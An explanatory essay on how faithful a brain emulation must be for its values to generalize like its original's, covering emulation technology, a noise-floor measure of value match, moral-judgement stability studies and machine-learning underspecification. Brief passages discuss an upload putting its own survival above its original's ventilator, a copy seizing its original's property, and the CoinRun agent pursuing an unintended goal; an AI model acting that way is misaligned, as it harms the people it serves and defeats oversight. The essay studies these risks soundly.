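# How detailed a brain emulation must be for its values to generalize like the original person's

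## Brain emulation and the hope that an upload keeps its original's values

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that behaves as a brain does because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. One modeller might treat each brain cell as a single unit, while another includes the molecules inside it. A model that matches only the brain's outputs is a simulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out this definition in a 2008 roadmap, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps it.

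An upload is an emulation of one particular person, who is called its original. Nobody has made one. Neuroscientists want to use emulations to understand how memory and decisions arise, and clinicians would like to test treatments on them. Some people who worry about advanced AI are interested in uploads because an upload might keep its original's values without anyone having to write those values down. How well it would keep them depends on the upload's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original by some stated measure, and on which parts of the brain have to match.

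### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell specialised for passing signals. It collects electrical current through a tree of fine branches, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down a long fibre, the axon, to other cells. One spike from a given neuron looks much like the next, so most of the information is in when and how often the neuron spikes. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A mouse has about 70 million and a human about 86 billion, according to the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*.

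Where an axon meets another neuron, the two form a synapse. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's strength. Strengths change with experience, and most neuroscientists think much of what a brain learns is stored this way. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?", Троицкий вариант, 2026) compares such a map to a wiring diagram that shows where each wire goes and how many times it touches its neighbour, but not how strong the signal is at the contact or how learning alters it.

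A neuromodulator is a signalling chemical, such as dopamine or serotonin, that changes how neurons and synapses respond to their other inputs, often across a wide region. Much of the brain's supply of one neuromodulator, norepinephrine, comes from the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster of cells in the brainstem. In the mouse experiments covered by SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious "Blue Place" and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron*, neurons near the top of the cluster became active when the animals switched their choices after a bad outcome. Neurons near the bottom fired faster just before the animals ignored cues that might have led to a reward. One of these cells had an axon 70 centimetres long and supplied a very large volume of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A connectome could include every connection that cell makes without showing how much norepinephrine was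 present at a given moment, and so perhaps without showing whether the mouse would pursue the reward.

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some insulate axons; others, the star-shaped astrocytes, wrap around synapses, clear away used neurotransmitter and help feed the neurons. Glia do not fire spikes as neurons do, so models built around spikes usually leave them out. Scientific American's *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* reports that one cubic millimetre of mouse brain contained more than 200,000 cells, of which about 82,000 were neurons. Most of the rest were glia.

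### Recording, mapping and running

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three capabilities, the first of which is recording neural activity in a living animal. Fine electrodes can detect single spikes, but only in hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow under a microscope, reaches about a million neurons in mouse cortex but is too slow to separate individual spikes in many kinds of cell. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and record how the rest of the network responds. Modellers use recordings to set the model's parameters and then to test the finished model.

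The second capability is mapping structure, which destroys the brain. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images show shapes and contacts clearly but show little about molecules, including the receptors and ion channels that help determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it preserves labels for particular proteins.

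Running the model comes last. Each neuron gets an equation, which may just add up inputs and fire the neuron at a threshold, or may describe every type of ion channel. Each synapse gets a strength and, in better models, a plasticity rule for changing it. Some of these numbers are measured parameters, read from the brain. Others are fitted parameters, which the modellers adjust until the output looks right. The model also needs a real or virtual body so that it can sense and act.

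The three capabilities are advancing at different rates, which matters a good deal for uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental physical barrier to mapping a mammal's brain, since dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. They expect recording every neuron of a living mammal to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn how structure gives rise to function, then applying the rule to larger brains. If a human upload is made this way, its makers will have a detailed map of the original's wiring but very little direct evidence of how most of the original's neurons behaved. They will fill that gap with a rule learned from worms, fish and flies.

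### The safety hope

Someone who designs an AI from scratch has to give it human values by stating them or by training it on examples, and either method can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. An upload seems to avoid this problem. Suppose a doctor has never had to decide which of two patients gets the last ventilator. If she had to, her brain would produce a decision, and a model that reproduces the causes at work in her brain should reach the same decision when faced with the same two patients. Nobody needs to have asked her about ventilators or to know what principle she is following. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post on AI alignment, argues that the emulation carries over to unfamiliar situations "because you use the same brain on new tasks". The post sets aside, for the moment, the fact that a brain goes on learning.

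The hope also matters for AI safety, because uploaded safety researchers would help only if they kept their originals' values. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about a proposal by the researcher known as davidad, presents running safety researchers at higher speed as uploads as a third option, besides slowing AI down or making safety research more productive. Davidad said his plan might deliver human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

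Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has recalled workshops where everybody wished that uploads could arrive before artificial general intelligence (AI with the broad abilities of a person). He worried that the neuroscience needed for uploads would first make possible an AI built on principles borrowed from the brain, but without a human upbringing or a faithful copy of human emotions. He did not consider high-fidelity uploads less trustworthy than artificial general intelligence, and would have chosen them if he could see how to get them without getting the brain-inspired AI first.

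*Alignment as uploading with more steps* defines two degrees to which an upload might care about its original. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. In the post's extreme example, the emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person becomes a singleton, an agent with no rival anywhere. On the weak claim, if the emulation has a comfortable virtual environment and secure hardware, it would very probably want its original to survive and would take trouble to protect her. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, to the point where the emulation acts only to carry out what the original wanted before the upload and gives its own welfare no special weight. The author is confident of the weak claim, but grants that someone could break an emulation, for instance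 by running it 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. The author thinks the strong claim is approximately true of some people and false of others, and suspects that even where it holds, the alignment would weaken over time, because an emulation left to itself drifts away from its original's state of mind.

These definitions concern loyalty to the original, not whether the copy shares the original's values. An exact copy of a selfish man has all of his values and may therefore try to take his house, because the copy's selfishness now favors the copy. Conversely, an inexact copy might stay devoted to its original but judge the ventilator case differently. If uploads are to do important work on other people's behalf, the ventilator case matters more, and there the argument requires the emulation to match the original brain in every respect that affects the judgement.

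### The technology in late 2026

Mapping has moved fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete connectomes of the worm. A map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, appeared in 2024. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a diagram that joins a fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. On 3 September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus. It is the largest brain map so far, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. More maps are likely. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome,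 is working to extend the technique to other parts of biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

Mapping of mammal brains is far behind. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, with more than 500 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it has about 120,000 neurons, while Scientific American gives 82,000. The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, is less than a millionth of a brain, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Cost has been one obstacle. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse connectome could take 17 years, and that human proofreading alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The Asimov Press essay argues that better microscopy,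 protein labels and automatic tracing have cut this to about five years and $100 million, but that is a projection, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse connectome.

Recordings of neural activity are even more limited. By 2025 researchers had recorded roughly half of the worm's neurons at once and about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain, mostly at speeds too slow to follow spikes. No one had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

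Simulated worms reproduce some basic behaviours, and a fly model built from the 2024 connectome now moves a virtual body. Its makers, the startup Eon Systems, intend to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That timetable seems too short, given the essay's estimate that the mouse map alone would take five years. Nobody has emulated a mammal's brain, though the size of some models can suggest otherwise. Dueweke (2025) describes a virtual mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Since no one has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, the model's wiring cannot be a copy of any one mouse's. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and simulated about five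 minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

The newest human project is Stanford's "digital twin" of the human brain, announced on 2 November 2026. Stanford will train this AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields, not single neurons, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the project is feasible or useful. Even if it succeeds, the model will be a simulation and not a copy of any particular person.

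Specialists also disagree about which biological details a copy would need, a question that Zanichelli and colleagues call central and unresolved. Some experts think a neuron-by-neuron reconstruction would be enough, while others expect to need detail down to individual molecules. Nobody has settled the importance of glia, hormones, neuromodulators, plasticity rules or the direct electrical contacts between some neurons. The Asimov Press essay's list of essentials includes the connectome, some non-neuronal cells, hormones and changes in wiring, and the essay's author concedes that no existing model has everything on the list. He began working on emulation chiefly to reduce the risks of AI, but says he is now less sure of that rationale because AI is moving so fast.

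The survey proposes collecting every kind of data from the same small animals and testing which details the models can do without. This is sensible and may work well for feeding or grooming. It is less clear that it can show which details a person's moral judgement depends on, because flies don't make moral choices. The survey does not address this problem because it leaves ethics and the preservation of personality outside its scope.

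*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the inheritance of human values among the supposed safety advantages of emulation, along with two doubts. One is that people are often not very nice, so even a perfect copy may be unsafe to trust with power. The other is that inheriting values might take higher fidelity than making an agent that is good enough to be economically useful. If Bostrom is right about the second, there is a range of fidelity in which an upload can do its original's job, and perhaps convince the original's colleagues, but has different values. The first uploads could well fall in that range, because commercial pressure would favour using them as soon as they could do the work.

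## What it means for an upload's values to match in new situations

Value generalization is how a person's values lead to choices in situations unlike any the person has faced. The doctor in the ventilator example formed her views about fairness, need and duty on ordinary wards, and she has to apply them to a kind of case she never met there. Her upload's values match hers only if the upload applies them in the same way.

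An upload could remember every patient the doctor treated and read a chest X-ray as well as she can, yet weigh a young mother against an older man differently than she does. But memory and skill also affect choices, so an upload that misremembers how often pneumonia patients recover may pick a patient the doctor would not have picked, even if it cares about exactly what she cares about. A comparison of their values therefore has to state the relevant facts in each case, so that both choose using the same information. Personality is closer to values but less specific, since two equally warm and conscientious doctors can disagree about who should get the ventilator.

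Whether an upload's values match the original's is a separate question from whether it is conscious or is the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines an upload in which a computational element duplicates the input and output of every neuron, and of every other part of the brain that matters. This upload, which he calls a functional isomorph, would respond to the same inputs as the original's brain would, so its choices would match. Whether it would be conscious is disputed. Biological theorists of consciousness think no computer could be, while Chalmers leans towards the view that the right causal organisation is enough. Matching values also wouldn't make the upload the same person. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of him would share all his qualities and still be someone else, because if somebody killed him and spared the twin, he would be dead. A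 person's values can also change without making her someone else, as when a doctor changes her mind about ventilators.

### Three standards of match

Suppose one of the two patients is a mother of three with a 40 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator, and the other is a childless man with a 70 per cent chance. If the doctor decided this case a hundred times, with no memory of her earlier answers, she would choose the man about 90 times. The other times, the thought of the children or the kind of day she was having would lead her to choose the mother.

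The simplest standard is that the upload makes the same choice as the original in each case. Suppose the doctor chooses the man 90 per cent of the time. An upload that chose him only 55 per cent of the time would pass more often than it failed, even though it is close to tossing a coin and she has a fairly firm view. A perfect copy would sometimes fail, because its answer and the doctor's, given independently, would differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, of cases.

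A fairer standard requires the upload to make each choice with the same probability as the original person. The 55 per cent upload fails this standard and the perfect copy passes, whatever answer either gives on a single occasion. The probabilities cover everything the description of the case leaves out, such as mood and tiredness, so they needn't mean that brains are fundamentally random.

Both of these comparisons concern a single moment. Suppose that the doctor and an upload that, like her, chooses the man 90 per cent of the time now work through the same bad winter and talk to the same bereaved families. She comes to give more weight to dependants, and by spring she chooses him only half the time. The upload, whose synapses change by a slightly wrong rule, still chooses him 90 per cent of the time. It had her values on the day of the scan, but it fails the standard that its values should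 change as hers do when both learn and reflect. This test is fair only if both have the same experiences. An upload that spent the winter in a quiet virtual room could keep its old view without failing the standard.

How strict the standard should be depends on what the upload will do. An upload that runs for an afternoon to answer one question probably only needs to make each choice with the same probability as the original. Some people hope to run uploaded safety researchers at high speed. These uploads would live through subjective years of work and argument, so they would also need to change as the originals would have.

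### A definition with a noise floor

Let x be a situation with two options, and let p_O(x) and p_U(x) be the probabilities that the original and the upload choose one particular option. The distance between them is

D(x) = |p_U(x) − p_O(x)|.

With more than two options, D(x) is half the sum of the differences over all of them. The original also has a noise floor, N(x), which is how much her own choices vary when someone puts the same situation to her twice. A natural measure is the chance that her two answers differ, which for two options is

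N(x) = 2 × p_O(x) × (1 − p_O(x)).

Now let S be the set of situations in which people intend to rely on the upload, and let ε be a tolerance that they state in advance. The upload matches the original on S if

D(x) ≤ N(x) + ε for every x in S.

S includes situations in which nobody has ever compared the upload with the original person. The definition applies to how values change over time only if the description of each situation x includes a history, so that "the mother and the man, after the bad winter" and "the mother and the man, on the day of the scan" are different situations.

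Here are some made-up figures for the doctor, with a tolerance of 0.05. The probabilities are for giving the ventilator to the patient with the better odds.

| Situation | Original | Upload | D | N | N + ε | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient will probably recover, the other almost certainly won't | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Yes |
| The mother and the man | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.23 | Yes |
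| The patient with the worse odds is already on the ventilator | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | No |

If the doctor's colleagues had tried only the first two cases, they would have found that the upload matched the doctor across the whole tested range, meaning the kinds of situation in which someone has compared the two. The third case involves taking a ventilator away from someone, which the doctor would almost never do and the upload would do nearly half the time. An average would hide this difference, since in a set of 100 cases, with 99 like the mother's and the man's and one like the third, the average D is only 0.103.

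The definition is weak when the original person is close to undecided. If the doctor were evenly split, N would be 0.5, and since an upload's probability of choosing the man can't differ from hers by more than 0.5, every upload would pass, including one that always chose him. That may not matter in a single case, because she could have made either choice herself. But over thousands of such cases, that upload would produce a pattern of decisions she never would. Someone who cares about the pattern can drop N and require D to be within the tolerance, but would then need a very precise estimate of the original's probabilities.

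### How often people reverse their own moral judgements

Psychologists estimate N by asking people the same question again after a gap. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether a character should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Six to eight days later the same people rated the dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories less familiar. About half of the ratings changed. On average, 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from supporting the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse, with rates for individual dilemmas ranging from 8 to 20 per cent. Ratings that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so these were not just small shifts around the midpoint. More than half of the participants crossed on at least one dilemma.

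Some participants might have changed their minds after thinking it over. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a change made after reflection should last, so they brought 241 of them back for a third round a week later. People who had changed their answers before were more likely to change them again. This suggests that most of the changes were noise, and an upload could match the original person's values without reproducing each one.

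Decisions about kidneys are closer to the doctor's problem. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two experiments had 52 people in the analysis. Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and on these participants gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. The other three divided people. One compared a patient who would gain 10 years and had an elderly dependant with a patient who would gain 20 years and had none, among other differences. On that pair, the average participant gave their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. N is about 0.24 for someone with that level of consistency, and 0.02 for someone at 99 per cent.

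So N depends heavily on the situation and also on the person. On the divisive pairs, individuals ranged from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 100 per cent, and only 5 of the 52 never wavered on any pair. An upload's makers therefore couldn't use a population average for N. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. On the pair with the elderly dependant, people averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that differed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds on the others. When asked on screen to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

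Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and they were least steady when each patient had several advantages over the other. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, though the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which. Few people would mind if an upload did not tire as the original person did, but if it could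 not work out what it thought as she would have, it would fail the path standard in the way that matters most.

Earlier questions can also affect later answers. *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments* (Faiciuc, 2025), a conference poster, reports an experiment in which 179 people repeatedly answered a version of the bridge dilemma, where sacrificing one person on a bridge saves others, as the number of lives at stake rose and fell. Most people stayed consistent, but for 24.6 per cent the answer flipped at some threshold or depended on whether the number had been rising or falling. For such people, two tests present the same situation only if the earlier questions are also the same.

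Researchers already use noise floors to grade a much cruder kind of copy, the "digital twin", which is a language model supplied with one person's answers to many questions. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 2,058 Americans answer 500 questions, then answer 88 of them again about two weeks later. Most of the repeated questions were experiments on biased reasoning or decisions about what to buy. On average, people matched their own earlier answers with 81.72 per cent accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Twins built from this data reached 71.7 per cent, or about 87.7 per cent of the human benchmark, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), although they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for. If a language model that contains nothing of the person's brain can get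 this close on familiar kinds of question, a good average score for an upload is weak evidence that it would handle the ventilator as its original would.

### Values that refer to oneself

Some values refer to the person who holds them, and philosophers call these indexical, after words such as "I" and "here". They can bring even a perfect copy into conflict with its original, as when the selfish man's copy tries to take his house. Suppose the doctor is now a patient, her upload is running on a computer in the basement, and the hospital has enough power for her ventilator or the computer but not both. Each strongly wants to survive, so she would power the ventilator and the upload would power the computer. D is therefore close to 1, its maximum, even though the copying introduced no errors.

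Whether the upload's values match the doctor's depends on how the options are described. The doctor and the upload give opposite answers if the options are "power to the ventilator" and "power to the computer", but the same answer if they are "power to you" and "power to the other one". The second description is the right one for checking whether the scan captured the doctor's dispositions. A hospital deciding whether to let the upload control the electricity needs the first, because which machine stays on is what matters to the patients.

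"My family" is a harder case, because the words still pick out the same people. The doctor and her upload both want her daughter to be safe and should act alike if the girl is in danger, but they may disagree about which of them should raise her. Chalmers describes a man called Dave who is still alive after being uploaded. Chalmers thinks it natural to hold that the biological Dave keeps his rights to Dave's friends and possessions and that the digital Dave does not inherit them. A digital Dave who agreed would stay away from the house, while one who believed he was Dave might well move in. Although identity is not itself a value, an upload's beliefs about its identity can determine how it acts on values that refer to itself.

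*Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests "re-centering" values that refer to the person who holds them, so that they refer to the emulation instead, but concedes that this can fail when values are highly indexical. Its author wants to solve mathematics problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and would not be satisfied if somebody else solved them. An upload could easily adopt that wish. But if a woman cares about living out her life in the body she was born with, her upload inherits a wish about a body it no longer has, and none of her past choices show what it should do about that. The problem mostly disappears for the post's opposite extreme, an altruist who gives himself no special weight, since he and his upload would want the same things to happen in the world.

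### When nobody can ask the original

Measuring D requires asking the original person, which will probably be impossible for the first uploads. Chalmers notes that many people expect the first method of uploading to destroy the brain, as today's synapse-level mapping does. After such a scan, there may well be a fact about what the doctor would have done in a new situation, but nobody can observe it.

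Once the original person has died, the comparison can use only the answers she gave while she was alive. The upload's makers can reset it and give it the same case ten thousand times, so they can estimate how often it chooses each option as precisely as they like. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study saw each repeated pair at most 20 times. If a person chooses one option 90 per cent of the time, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish her reliably from an upload that chooses it 80 per cent of the time.

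Someone who planned to be scanned could answer thousands of questions beforehand, and testers could reserve some of them for testing the upload. This would cover more situations, but some of the most important ones an upload will face cannot happen to a biological person. For example, it may have to decide whether to make a thousand copies of itself, or whether to let one of them stop running. The original could predict what she would do, but people often predict their own choices wrongly, and the upload would be facing the real choice.

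Other routes to an upload don't clearly avoid the problem. In the gradual uploading that Chalmers describes, tiny devices learn the behaviour of individual neurons and replace them one at a time, so a complete original and a complete upload never exist at the same time. A nondestructive scan would leave the doctor alive to answer questions, but when Chalmers wrote, no foreseeable technology could record neurons and synapses in enough detail without damaging them. Even with such a scan, her life and the upload's would start to differ as soon as the upload began to run. For situations outside the tested range, the case for a small D has to rest on how the upload works inside, particularly how many of its parameters are measured and how many are fitted.

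## Why an imperfect emulation is a learned approximation

Every realistic plan for an upload involves fitting some parameters to data, so the result has a lot in common with an ordinary machine-learning system. Two such systems can pass the same tests but behave quite differently in a new situation.

### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's software by simulating the other machine's low-level workings. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, applied the word to brains, and a footnote in their roadmap gives a strict version of the definition. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I its input and O its output. The brain moves from one state to the next by a rule f and produces its output by a rule g:

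x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer model has a state X, a rule F that updates the state, and a rule G that turns the state into output. It simulates the brain if it gives the same output as the brain for the same input, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as f, the brain's own update rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes a model that passes through quite different states and gets the right outputs only because somebody chose G to produce them.

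Probably no model of a brain could meet the strict version. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between two systems grows until they behave differently. They suggest a softer version, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then do something the brain might have done, though not necessarily what it did.

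Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

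A model can emulate a brain at one level of detail while only simulating it at a finer one. Suppose a model represents every neuron in the doctor's brain but uses a simple formula for each. It emulates her network of neurons, because it reproduces which cell drives which. But it only simulates the individual neuron, since the formula matches the cell's firing without reproducing the molecules that cause it. Computer emulators can similarly ignore the electronics without harm, because they reproduce the bits in memory. If a brain has no level below which the details stop mattering, the diary problem recurs within each neuron. Recordings of a neuron on calm days may not show how it fires in an emergency, just as the diary doesn't show what happened when the writer was six.

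### Models that agree on tests and differ elsewhere

The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours 3 and 7 over 4 and 6. Similarly, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind as the training data but kept back for testing.

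To detect the problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The models in each group differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. They did about equally well on held-out data, but their performance differed on inputs that were unlike the training data in some practically important way. If every model had got worse by the same amount, the likely cause would have been a flaw in the data, such as the surgeons' ink marks that one skin-cancer model had learned to look for. Because the models got worse by different amounts, the researchers conclude that the data had left the behaviour open and chance had determined it.

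*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way to deliberately train several models that perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. It concludes that performance on familiar data is not a reliable guide to which model will do best on unfamiliar data. It also warns that a model can do well on one unfamiliar dataset by accident. For the same reason, a few surprising questions may not be enough to certify an upload.

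The case closest to values is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its makers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran skilfully to the end and missed the coin. Going for the coin and going to the end had earned identical scores throughout training, and the agent had learned to go to the end. An upload with the doctor's medical skill and slightly different priorities would be equally hard to spot, because it would appear to work normally.

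These hidden differences can be large. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds and reached similar scores, then trained them all further on the same task. On examples like those in the further training, the median model was 89 per cent accurate, and models that never learned to generalize did as well as models that did. On unfamiliar kinds of examples, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. When the researchers repeated the further training of seven models with fourteen different orderings of the data, most generalized about as well or as badly as before, and only borderline ones changed much. So the first stage of training mostly determined how each model would generalize from later training.

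An upload will also go on learning after the scan. If it resembles these models, it could match the doctor on the first day and then learn different lessons than she would from the same bad winter. The comparison is imperfect because the 278 models started from random numbers, while an upload would start from a map of her brain.

### The argument and a worked example

Applied to uploads, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

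1. Data constrain a fitted model only in the respects that the data bear on.
2. Every feasible emulation has fitted parts.
3. Some of an upload's choices in new situations depend on those parts.
4. So matching the original on tests does not secure matching values.

An upload that passes every test could still have values that differ from the original person's. This argument doesn't establish that they will differ, or by how much.

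Suppose the doctor sometimes has to decide whether to approve a risky operation. She weighs the gain to the patient against the harm, and stress makes the harm weigh more with her. She approves the operation if

2 × gain − harm × (1 + 3 × stress)

is positive, where stress runs from 0 on a quiet day to 1 in an emergency. Her upload's makers left out the chemistry that carries stress, a role that neuromodulators such as norepinephrine may play in a real brain. The upload therefore approves the operation if 2 × gain − harm is positive.

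| Gain | Harm | Stress | Original's score | Upload's score | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −10 | −1 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 4 | No |

On quiet days the doctor and the upload always agree, because the missing term is zero. They can also agree under stress, when the operation is so good or so bad that the extra weight on harm doesn't change the decision. In the last row, the doctor refuses and the upload approves. D, as defined earlier, is therefore 0 in the first three rows and 1 in the last. In this example, each gives the same answer to the same case every time, so the noise floor is zero and doesn't account for the disagreement.

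In general, the doctor and her upload disagree whenever twice the gain is more than the harm but no more than harm × (1 + 3 × stress). At full stress, that includes every operation for which twice the gain is between one and four times the harm. Stress only makes the doctor more cautious, so the upload would be slightly more reckless than she is in emergencies, performing some operations that she would decline.

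More testing on quiet days would not help determine the 3 in the doctor's formula, because her answers on those days would be the same if that number were 0 or 50.

Fitting can also hide an omission. Suppose all the tests took place on a moderately busy ward where stress was always 0.2, so the doctor weighed harm at 1.6 times its face value. The upload has no stress term, but its makers notice that it approves operations too readily, so they set its weight on harm to a constant 1.6. It now matches her on every test, but it is too cautious on quiet days. With a gain of 3 and a harm of 5, the doctor's score is 1 and she approves, while the upload's score is −2 and it refuses. The upload is also still too reckless in emergencies. In the one from the table, its score is 2.8, so it approves an operation she would refuse.

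### How much the data leave open

The first premise is true almost by definition, but it can make data seem less informative than they are. If the upload's makers had included a stress term of unknown strength, they could have estimated that strength, about 3, from a few well-chosen cases at a stress of 0.5. They could then have predicted the doctor's choices in emergencies without observing any emergencies. If a model has the right form, data from a limited range can make it accurate well outside that range.

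The CoinRun experiments show something similar. In the 2021 work, the agent became more likely to go for the coin as its training levels became more varied. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a little variety was enough to rule out the wrong goal. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere in the level.

Size may also help. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far apart the predictions were of language models that differed only in their random seed, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Late in training, larger models slowly came back into agreement, while smaller ones never did. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for common words and grammatical words such as "the" than for rare words and words that carry content. If uploads are similar,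 they will agree with their originals first about everyday matters, and later and less reliably about unusual ones like the ventilator case.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that the simplest way to fake many examples of a thing is to be that thing, and Sandberg applies this principle to uploads in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. If an upload passed thousands of varied tests, its success would be difficult to explain unless it worked roughly as the original did. This is a good reason to vary the tests, but the argument is weaker when an omission affects none of them. For example, an upload that lacked the doctor's stress response could still pass if it were tested only on quiet days.

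One could object to the second premise that measured brain structure constrains an emulation much more than a record of behaviour would. This is the best reason to prefer emulations to imitations. In the same dialogue, davidad says that training a network on neural activity would be only "a little bit better" than training it on words, because the network could still generalize wrongly. He thinks that if researchers instead measured the physical facts that determine the brain's activity, they could deduce what the brain would do, and the built-in biases of any learned components would have no effect.

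A situation that is new to the doctor may not be new to her neurons. When she has to choose who gets the last ventilator, each cell in her cortex receives spikes from the same neighbours as always, probably in patterns similar to those of an ordinary day. If the upload's formula for a cell is accurate over the usual range of inputs, it can be accurate here too. A model fitted to her behaviour lacks this protection, because its data consist of cases and this case is new. The upload's protection is weakest when a new situation also changes the conditions inside the brain. In an emergency, her neurons may be exposed to more norepinephrine than in any experiment used to fit the formula.

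Even so, some parameters will be fitted. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring parameters from structure alone leaves many degrees of freedom unconstrained, and that passive recordings often don't determine them either. Data on structure and activity from the same individual are extremely rare. Davidad's own plan includes a machine-learning team that would learn how to turn a scan labelled with membrane proteins into equations for the brain's activity. So his upload would also contain a learned approximation, though of how cells behave rather than how a person behaves.

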